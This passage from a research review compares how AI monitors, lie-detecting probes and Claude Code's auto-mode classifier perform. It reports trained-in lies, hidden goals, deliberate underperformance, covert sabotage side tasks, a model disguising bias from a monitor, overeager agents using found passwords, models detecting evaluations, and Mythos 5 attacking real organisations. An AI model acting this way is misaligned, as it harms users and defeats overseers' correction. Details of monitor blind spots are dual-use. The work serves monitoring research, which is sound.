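| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still ranked lies that models had been trained to tell above honest answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Cooney and colleagues had set every threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, which evidently suited these models badly. Resetting the probe's threshold using the models' own honest answers might recover some of the lost accuracy.

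The threshold also affected an earlier result for this probe. Apollo reported a sensitivity of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, sensitivity was 73%.

All three detectors had lost accuracy on the trained models. To find out whether training had made the lies harder to detect, Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to give untrained models the same hidden belief about the user's gender. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions remained close to chance, so they failed to detect this kind of lie even when it was prompted. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its drop in accuracy.

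A language model that read the trained models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and this selection favors a monitor that reads reasoning.

### Failures left out of training

Safety classifiers usually train on huge collections of known failures, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own classifiers on a restricted set of conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests those classifiers on seven kinds of failure that the training set left out.

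They also added two detectors of unusual inputs. One measures *perplexity*, which is how surprising a language model finds the text after training on safe conversations. The other measures *Mahalanobis distance*, which is how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe training conversations, allowing for how much the safe ones normally vary. The monitor's final score is a weighted sum of the classifier's score and the detectors' scores. These are the sensitivities with Gemma 2 9B, at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar harmless conversations:

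| Failure | Classifier alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful replies | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Concealed use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report an average of 39% for the classifier alone and about 45% with added detectors, but these averages include the familiar failures as an eighth category. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the averages are 31% and 39%, so including the easy, familiar category raised the classifier's average by 8 percentage points.

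Neither average predicts how well a monitor would work in practice, because MOOD gives each kind of failure equal weight. The classifier would catch most new failures if they resembled attempts to control the user, and almost none if they involved tools. Developers of commercial classifiers also use much broader training data. MOOD is more useful for testing how well a monitor detects failures that its training data doesn't cover.

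The added detectors flag unusual conversations, which may be harmless. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, and the classifier alone flagged none of them. Adding the perplexity detector raised the false positive rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis detector raised it to 98.4%. Including 20 harmless Swahili conversations in the Mahalanobis detector's training data lowered the rate to 7.6% with no loss in average sensitivity. A developer can therefore correct this kind of false alarm with a few examples once it appears, but users may trigger many others before then.

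More varied training data might help a classifier recognize kinds of failure it wasn't trained on. To test this, Feng and colleagues added six of the seven unfamiliar kinds to the training data and tested the classifier on the seventh. Any improvement might only mean that one of the six resembled the seventh, so they also trained separate classifiers, each with one extra kind, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. Training on all six together worked much better for concealed tool use and scheming, but made little difference for most of the other kinds.

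### A much larger training set

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found far better transfer with probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, many times the variety used in most earlier studies. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts either a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation.

About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The assistant replies yes or no, and the dataset includes both truthful and false replies after both honest and deceptive answers. "Yes" is a lie in some transcripts and the truth in others, so a probe can't identify lies from that word alone. The researchers also kept transcript length and the number of messages from predicting the label.

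They describe the dataset as "largely artificial" because most of it consists of simple tests or settings that would be unrealistic for a deployed advanced model. It is also almost entirely off-policy for the models they monitored.

The main test used AI agents working on tasks in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, the researchers also instructed the agent to complete a harmful side task that the user had not requested. The positives were the first step that served the side task and every step after it. The negatives were the earlier steps and every step of the honest runs. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and the probe compared the model's activations for "yes" and "no".

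The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest language models that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger when the false positive rate was limited to 1%. At that rate, with the largest Qwen agent, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a much larger language model.

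These results are strong evidence that a probe trained on artificial, off-policy data can still transfer. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the researchers reached the full training set. Hopkins and colleagues had found no benefit from adding more types of lie, but they used far fewer types, monitored smaller models and did not use probes. It isn't clear which difference matters most. Model size mattered in *Telling FIBS*, where every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family.

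The results are less informative about subtle or spontaneous sabotage. The agents were following instructions, and a monitor that reads only actions reached an AUROC of 0.977, which suggests that most of the sabotage was visible in what they did. The instruction may also have left traces in the activations, although counting earlier steps of the same runs as negatives makes those traces less useful to a probe. For BashArena, the added question asked specifically about "a hidden side task", and this wording raised the AUROC by up to 0.12 over the more general question. The 1% false positive rate applies to single steps, so the rate for whole runs would be higher.

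### The same denial, true and false

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether probes can detect a lie that leaves no evidence in the text. They used two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one of them had learned the goal in training, so only that model's denial is false. With the models' reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure.

A monitor that reads only text must give identical denials the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5 however capable it was. A probe can do better only if the models' activations differ. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

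This comparison removes textual clues, but the two models also have different weights, which could affect the activations in ways unrelated to lying. A second comparison contrasted, within a single model, denials of a goal it had with denials of goals it did not have. These denials differ in text because they name different goals, so each comparison controls for a difference that the other leaves in place. Across eight models, the AUROC was above 0.90 for five, just over 0.80 for two and 0.63 for one.

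Detection was much less reliable at a strict threshold. With a false positive rate of at most 2%, the median detection rate for lies was 40%, with a range of 5% to 94%. Simply measuring how strongly the model itself leaned toward admitting the lie gave a median of 39%.

The probe's AUROC was 0.63 on the model that had learned to underperform on math questions. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an earlier example of the model underperforming. The researchers suspect that without this reminder, the model did not fully represent the goal it was denying. If they are right, the low score reflects a problem with the test case as much as with the probe.

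Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on them. In a similar test, the new probe's median was 0.94. Much of the apparent spectrum effect, in which trained-in lies were hard to detect, was therefore a limitation of the earlier probe. However, the two tests were not identical, and the new probe had access to the models' reasoning, which revealed the hidden goal.

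The study's closest test of spontaneous lying used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely, without instructing the models to lie. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. But a language model had rated each answer from 0 (fully truthful) to 100 (maximally deceptive), and the researchers kept only answers rated below 10 or above 90. This excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers, including the partial truths and evasions that would be hardest to classify. The two ultrasound studies with perfect sensitivity may likewise have benefited from leaving out ambiguous scans.

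## Does the same deployed monitor score differently on real and invented cases?

Most of the monitors in these tests were research prototypes, but the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is in everyday use. In tests by Anthropic and outside researchers, it missed 5.7% of invented attempts to steal data, 11% of clearly dangerous commands and 17% of dangerous actions from real sessions. In a test of ambiguous requests, auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. The difficulty of the cases probably explains much of this spread, but the tests also differ in other ways.

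### What the classifier reads

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked users to approve most of these actions, and they said yes 93% of the time. In auto mode, a language model approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as shell commands. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't read the output of the agent's tools, so it can't always check facts the agent has looked up, such as who owns a computing job.

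The classifier's first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. Auto mode blocks the action only if both stages flag it.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode allows file reads and searches because they change nothing, and it allows edits inside the project folder because the user can review them later through version control.

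### Anthropic's three test sets

Anthropic measured false positives on real tool calls from its own employees, and misses on two sets of dangerous actions:

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 1,000 synthetic data-theft attempts | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |

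The synthetic attempts include sending sensitive data to an outside website and pushing code to an untrusted repository. In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed, for example by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic collected the overeager actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or the problem was discovered later. There are only 52 of them because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to notice and label it.

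A miss rate of 17% corresponds to 9 of the 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic attempts is about 4% to 7%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.)

The second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also let through about 4% of the synthetic data-theft attempts and about 11% of the real overeager actions that the first stage had caught. A developer with only the synthetic set would have concluded that the second stage lowered sensitivity by 4 percentage points, but it lowered sensitivity on the real actions by about 10.

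Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the history of shared code. The synthetic set probably tests this judgment much less, because few users say anything that could be mistaken for permission to send their passwords to a stranger's server.

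The two sets therefore differ in the type of misbehavior as well as in whether it happened. A fairer test would compare real overeager actions with invented ones.

Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage, decide what the classifier should read, and measure the miss rate, so the miss rate on new cases may be higher.

### One clearly dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

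The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped 6, and 110 got past both. Testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The classifier and the testers judged the same commands, so this is strong evidence that the classifier catches more of the blatantly dangerous ones than people clicking through requests do. The gap may be a different size for developers working on their own projects, because they have more to lose.

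The study can't show how well the classifier detects subtle danger. It also doesn't report false positives, and a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, one or two of them could account for all 116 misses, and the sample would be less informative than its size suggests. Even so, letting through 11% of commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous is a real weakness.

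### Deliberately ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. The 128 prompts are requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. They vary in how direct they are, how many targets the wording could cover, and whether a mistake would affect important systems.

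One prompt, for example, includes the phrase "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The simulated system also contains jobs with very similar names that the agent must leave alone. For each prompt, Ji and colleagues used the ticket, owner and environment in the request to list the permitted targets. A language model then used this list to judge every action that changed something.

The agent attempted 253 such actions, 142 of them unsafe and 111 safe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe ones, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), and blocked 22 of the safe ones, a false positive rate of 19.8%. But 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. On the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%).

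Even among reviewed actions, the classifier's miss rate depended on the task. The published counts imply that it missed 15 of 30 unsafe job cancellations but 29 of 35 unsafe actions in the file-deletion task. A different mix of the two tasks would have noticeably changed the overall rate.

Ji and colleagues also found that auto mode missed 94% of unsafe actions when the prompt named a single target, compared with 78% when it covered a broad range. They suspect that the classifier reacts to commands affecting many things at once and doesn't check whether the user authorized each target. The evidence is weak because the mix of tasks also changed and the confidence intervals overlap, although the paper states that they don't.

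Compared with running the same agent without any checks, auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed | Harmless actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | None | |
| Clearly dangerous command | 1,053 | 11.0% | None | |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | None | |
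| Real tool calls | None | | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70.3% | 69 | 31.9% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81.0% | 111 | 19.8% |

The largest gap between neighboring miss rates is from 17% on the real overeager actions to 70.3% on the ambiguous requests. Case difficulty is the most likely reason for most of it. Anthropic traced most of its misses to mistakes about consent, and Ji and colleagues built a whole test out of questions about consent, with permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They attribute the gap to the different workload and do not consider it a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. (They describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but it comes from the 52 selected actions.)

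These cases are difficult partly because the classifier can't read tool output. If the only record of a job's owner is in that output, the classifier has to classify the action without that information. A monitor with access to tool output might do better on the same cases, although Anthropic found that adding tool output and the agent's messages made its classifier worse on the overeager actions.

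Difficulty had the same effect on the false positive rates. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the 10,000 real tool calls, most of which were presumably routine. It blocked 31.9% of the safe actions in the ambiguous test, which were hard negatives, such as restarting exactly the service that the user had asked about.

The last two rows differ because the classifier doesn't check every action. Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits it never saw. These edits raise the whole system's miss rate but lower its false positive rate, because auto mode can't wrongly block an action it doesn't check. The 70.3% miss rate is a better measure of the classifier's judgment, while 81.0% is the rate a user doing these tasks would experience.

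That second figure also depends on how the test environment works. Some of its project files stand in for live systems, so changing a line in one could amount to deleting someone's data. In many ordinary projects the user could undo the same edit, but not in projects whose files hold the state of a live system.

Differences in labeling may account for some of the errors. Ji and colleagues count an action as safe if it touches only permitted targets, while Anthropic's rules treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it. If a user remarks that a job needs attention and the agent cancels that job, Ji and colleagues would count a block as a false alarm, but it may be correct under Anthropic's rules. Of the 22 false alarms, 13 were for restarting services, often in production, where Anthropic's default rules call for particular caution.

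A human reviewer agreed with the language model's labels on 44 of 50 actions. Changing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. Disagreement at the same rate across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels, so labeling errors could change the results more than that, but they couldn't plausibly lower a 70% miss rate to 17%.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found a high miss rate, using a different labeling rule. It tested auto mode on 97 everyday tasks from AgentDojo and counted every tool call that a task didn't need as one the system should refuse. Auto mode allowed 54% of these calls, or 30% when more harmful calls counted for more. It refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of the calls that the tasks did need.

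The 54% is not comparable with the miss rates in the table. One of the "unneeded" calls checked an account balance while updating a rent payment, which is harmless. Anthropic designed the classifier to stop dangerous actions, so allowing such a call is not a failure by that standard.

The classifier also changed between tests. Anthropic's first tests and the ambiguous test both date from around spring 2026, so a new version is unlikely to explain the gap between 17% and 70.3%. By the time of the later study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic had given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research had tested it on synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions, and the changes lowered its miss rate on them from 12% to 7%. That improvement is substantial but much smaller than the differences between the easiest and hardest sets.

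Anthropic's current documentation lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier model, and some of the rules have changed too. The original rules blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch, but the current ones generally allow it, so a block that was correct in the spring could be a false alarm now. Anthropic's August post gives no new result for the 52 real actions.

Finally, the tests count different things. Each tester met one dangerous command, while a single ambiguous prompt could lead to several actions. When auto mode blocked a command to restart several services, the agent often retried them one at a time, and each new block counted as another false alarm. Ji and colleagues allowed for this clustering in their confidence intervals, but the clustering still affects the rates.

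The choice of unit also matters to users, because a low error rate per action can add up over a session. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, and errors are independent, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful there. Without knowing how long the sessions were or whether the blocked actions were dangerous, we can't tell whether these blocks were false alarms.

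### The rate in ordinary use

The classifier's miss rate in ordinary use depends on how often each kind of dangerous action occurs. Suppose every dangerous action it reviews resembles either the synthetic data theft or the ambiguous requests. If 10% resemble the ambiguous requests, the miss rate is 0.1 × 70.3% + 0.9 × 5.7% = 12%. If half do, it is 38%. Nobody has published the real proportions, and ordinary use also includes dangerous actions unlike those in either set.

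Questions of consent make up almost all of the hardest set, while the easiest set leaves most of them out. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks is not the rate on real traffic, and Ji and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results.

The 52 overeager actions are the closest of these sets to ordinary use because they happened during real work. But they come from one company's employees, who may give clearer instructions than most users or work on unusual systems. They also include only actions that someone noticed. If people tend to overlook the same subtle actions that the classifier misses, the true miss rate is higher than 17%. The interval of 9% to 30% accounts only for the small sample size.

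The false positive rate of 0.4% is better supported because it comes from 10,000 real tool calls. Even at that low rate, if 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous and the classifier caught 83% of them, only about 17% of its blocks would be correct. That may be acceptable because Anthropic designed auto mode so that a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once rather than ending the session.

Anthropic has also compared real sessions with and without auto mode. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The lower rate with auto mode is encouraging, but users who choose auto mode may do different work from those who don't. These percentages also don't give a miss rate, which would require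 reviewers to label a sample of unflagged actions.

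## How can anyone tell which test cases are truly misbehavior?

Measuring a monitor's sensitivity on real sessions, meaning the share of misbehavior it catches, requires first deciding which actions were misbehavior. The procedure for deciding is called the reference standard, and measured sensitivity depends on it as much as on the monitor. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases labeled as lies are really honest mistakes. A monitor that flags only the 800 real lies would score 80%, while one that repeats the labelers' errors and flags all 1,000 cases would score 100%.

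Some misbehavior is easy to label. If an agent deletes files that the user told it to keep, a reviewer can see this in the log. Deception is harder to label because the label depends on what the model believed and was trying to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector of *strategic deception*, which it defines as systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. The paper treats a model as having a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming that it does.

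### Reflex, role-play and changed beliefs

Behavior can mislead without intent. A stick insect fools predators with its shape, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Many examples of misleading AI behavior could be either reflex or strategy. For example, researchers in one experiment trained a model to summarize loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The training rewarded favoring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored groups more critically, which had the same effect without alerting the monitor.

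The model may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may just have learned a habit of describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues expect the second, because the training task was so narrow, but no one can tell from the summaries alone. A researcher would have to change the situation and see whether the behavior changes too. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly skeptical, it is probably repeating a trick that has worked before. They have the same doubt about Anthropic's sleeper agents, which may simply react to a trigger in the prompt.

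Role-play causes a different problem. One scenario in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a breach, the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, any more than an actor is when speaking a villain's lines.

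A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it then said it was Qwen. A tester who knows what Gemini normally says about itself would label this a lie. But Gemini kept to its answer when they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked who it was. The same request almost always made it drop a MASK character, and it also gave up the Qwen identity when the system prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement had probably changed Gemini's belief, so its answer was wrong but honest. Gemini's training might instead make it keep any identity that a developer states as fact. They think this is less likely, though their comparison with "pretend" prompts doesn't fully rule it out.

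This third problem affects any method that looks for contradictions between a model's answers in two settings, including the one Hopkins and colleagues initially used to label lies.

Labels can also miss real deception. In another MASK scenario, a church's staff know that the building has rodents, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any. The model admitted that they were but invented reassuring details, such as the pests staying well away from the sanctuary. MASK counted the reply as honest because it checks only whether a reply contradicts one chosen statement, in this case that the staff know about the rodents. Smith and colleagues found many ambiguous cases like this. They note that such errors do less harm when researchers use MASK for its original purpose, comparing how often different models lie.

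### Models that suspect a test

To find out whether models take such scenarios seriously, Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the system prompts from MASK and asked whether they would be likely to encounter each one in deployment. For comparison, they did the same with system prompts that developers had written for real applications. Every model except the smaller Gemma judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones.

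A yes-or-no question about whether a prompt is plausible may itself raise doubts, so they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who wrote each prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely for real ones. Neither question shows how a model interprets a prompt when nobody asks, but the novelistic style of the secret service reply suggests that Gemini took that scene as fiction without being asked.

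The "You are Qwen" prompts were far more believable to the models than MASK's. Implausible prompts invite role-play, but more realistic ones may not solve the labeling problem, at least when the prompt itself contains the false claim. The model may come to believe that claim.

Newer models often consider whether they are being tested, even when the prompt doesn't tell them to. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The figure comes from a single test and doesn't show how often the model believed it was being evaluated.

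A model may suspect it is being tested without writing so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has looked for signs of suspicion inside its models, and in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked these signs to a concrete choice the model made. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of how suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

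Staged positives are still useful for testing a monitor that looks for false statements, because a false statement in a role-play is still false. They are much less useful for testing a monitor that looks for deceptive intent. If the model had no such intent in these cases, a monitor that flags most of them could be detecting acting, while one that flags few of them could be correctly finding no intent.

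If the positives are staged scenarios and the negatives are everyday traffic, a probe might separate them by detecting that the model suspects a test, instead of detecting misbehavior. Taking the negatives from the same scenarios would remove much of this difference. But a harmless run in a test may not show how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognized the evaluation.

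A model's belief that a situation is unreal is not enough reason, though, to dismiss its bad behavior. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions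 a simulation.

A monitor meant to stop harmful actions should have flagged these runs regardless of what the model believed. Test cases are therefore much harder to label for detectors of lies and schemes than for monitors like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, whose testers can compare each action with what the user permitted.

### Ways around the labeling problem

Smith and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels. They find them valuable but doubt that any would be enough alone.

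One approach is to look for known falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a model must be able to state falsehoods knowingly to deceive strategically. But a tester still has to establish what the model believes, and it isn't clear whether a line in a role-play should count. *Telling FIBS* avoids much of this difficulty by using labels that anyone can check against known facts or the rest of the conversation, but these labels leave out deception by omission or selective framing.

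A second approach takes labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. Smith and colleagues considered this approach sound for the models of 2025, which needed written reasoning to carry out complicated plans. However, any deception the model doesn't write down is labeled "honest". A monitor that only recognizes written plans to deceive could therefore score perfectly while missing all other deception.

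*Monitoring Monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes, a model's written reasoning only needs to help identify what the model does, such as whether it will cause harm, and that we don't need to prove the reasoning faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. That is a good reason to read the reasoning to catch misbehavior, but a weaker reason to use it as the reference standard, which also has to identify the cases that a monitor reading the reasoning would miss.

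The approach has also become riskier since 2025. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best for a tested model was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much work without writing it down may also be able to plan a deception that way, though solving a math problem is different from deceiving someone.

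A third option is to train a secret into a model, so that researchers know what it is hiding. However, the training may produce only a reflex, or fail to give the model the intended belief, especially if the belief is implausible. And the better a model hides its secret, the harder it is to confirm that it has one. The best way to address these problems is to choose secrets that affect behavior. In 2025, for example, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was of a particular gender but not to reveal this directly. The belief still affected the models' behavior, which is evidence that they held it that doesn't rely on what they said about it. Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising, although it limits which beliefs researchers can study and doesn't fully rule out role-play.

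Researchers can also study cases that arise when agents do real or realistic work. An agent's actions may contradict what it says, which is better evidence than two contradictory statements. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this approach but warn that real cases have more possible explanations than staged ones and may include no strategic deception. They suggest that researchers could instead specify concrete behaviors to detect, such as changing a software test so that faulty code passes. A monitor for such behavior would be useful even if nobody knew what the model intended.

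Detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't claim that this will fail. They argue that nobody could show it had worked without confirmed examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would need such evidence before halting a deployment because of an alarm.

They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector provides useful information. However, the detector could be picking up on features of the game instead of lies. In Werewolf, for example, some players have a secret role that gives them reason to lie, and the detector might recognize the role. Researchers would therefore need to test it on several games.

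### Cases that nobody checks

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as misbehavior, the way testers collect labels can distort the results. Medical researchers have named several of these distortions, including *verification bias*, which arises when people who test positive are more likely to be checked against the reference standard and the study leaves out those who aren't checked.

Kohn and colleagues describe an extreme case, a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen indicates appendicitis in children. The study used surgeons' findings as the reference standard, so it included only children whose appendix had been removed, 1,366 in all. Children without the pain would rarely have had surgery, so few of them were included. The pain was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and 95% of those without it, which makes it look useless as a sign. Leaving out children without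 the pain had raised its apparent sensitivity and greatly lowered its apparent specificity.

OpenAI has published a comparison of its monitor's flags with employees' reports, which has a similar weakness. The monitor is a language model that checks the coding agents OpenAI's employees use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, it covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months. OpenAI said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, plus others they had not reported. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior.

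Suppose 100 runs contain misbehavior, 20 of them blatant and 80 subtle. Employees report 10 of the blatant ones. The monitor flags all 20 blatant runs and 20 of the subtle ones. Measured against the employee reports, its sensitivity is 100%, but its true sensitivity is only 40%. If the company also counts the flagged runs that reviewers confirm, it knows of 40 cases, and the measured sensitivity is still 100% because the monitor flagged all 40. The other 60 remain unknown because the monitor didn't flag them and no employee reported them.

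The comparison is still worth making, because a monitor that missed cases employees had noticed would clearly have a problem. A perfect match is also less reassuring when there are few reports. A monitor that misses 10% of such cases would still catch all 20 of 20 independently reported cases about 12% of the time.

A related bias, *differential verification*, arises when people who test negative get a weaker reference standard than people who test positive. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a test for a broken elbow, in which doctors ask the patient to straighten the arm. All 647 patients who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, only 58 had one, and doctors followed up the other 253 for later problems. Kohn and colleagues estimate that about six fractures among those 253 went uncounted, which made both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A company does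 something similar if it carefully reviews flagged transcripts but assumes that unflagged ones were harmless unless something later goes wrong.

### When the monitor helps set the label

*Incorporation bias* arises when a test's result helps determine the diagnosis it is compared with. In the study of the BNP test for heart failure, two cardiologists rightly made the final diagnosis without seeing the BNP result, but they did see the chest X-rays. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. As Kohn and colleagues point out, this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight.

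Researchers now often use language models to label the cases they test other language models on. Smith and colleagues had a model read whole MASK transcripts and judge whether they contained a lie. When the model disagreed with MASK's own labels, they frequently thought the model was right. Replacing MASK's labels with the model's would therefore correct some errors, but the model would then score 100% as a monitor by definition.

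The same bias can occur in a milder form when the monitor is only closely related to the labeling model. If both miss the same kind of subtle sabotage, the labeling model will mark it harmless, and the monitor's failure to flag it will count as correct. If a better monitor flagged the sabotage, its correct flags would count as false positives. The bias can also inflate probes' scores if researchers train and test them on labels from the same model, because a probe may learn to predict that model's mistakes.

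Using a model from another developer to label the cases may reduce the problem, but different models can still make the same mistakes. A stronger safeguard is to base the label on evidence that the monitor doesn't see, such as a log of what happened.

### A standard that misses the same cases

Even an independent reference standard may be wrong. If its errors are unrelated to the monitor's, they make the monitor look worse than it is. More often, the same cases are hard for both, which makes the monitor look better than it is.

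Kohn and colleagues illustrate this with whooping cough. The traditional standard is to grow the bacterium from a sample, which misses many infections. In a study of 212 patients with severe coughing fits, researchers combined several tests and concluded that 27 had the disease. The culture found only 8 of these cases, and a DNA test found 10, a sensitivity of 37%. If the culture alone had been the standard, the DNA test's sensitivity would have appeared to be 62.5% (5 of 8 cases), because infections that grow in a culture are also easier to detect by their DNA. The test's other five detections were correct but would have counted as false alarms.

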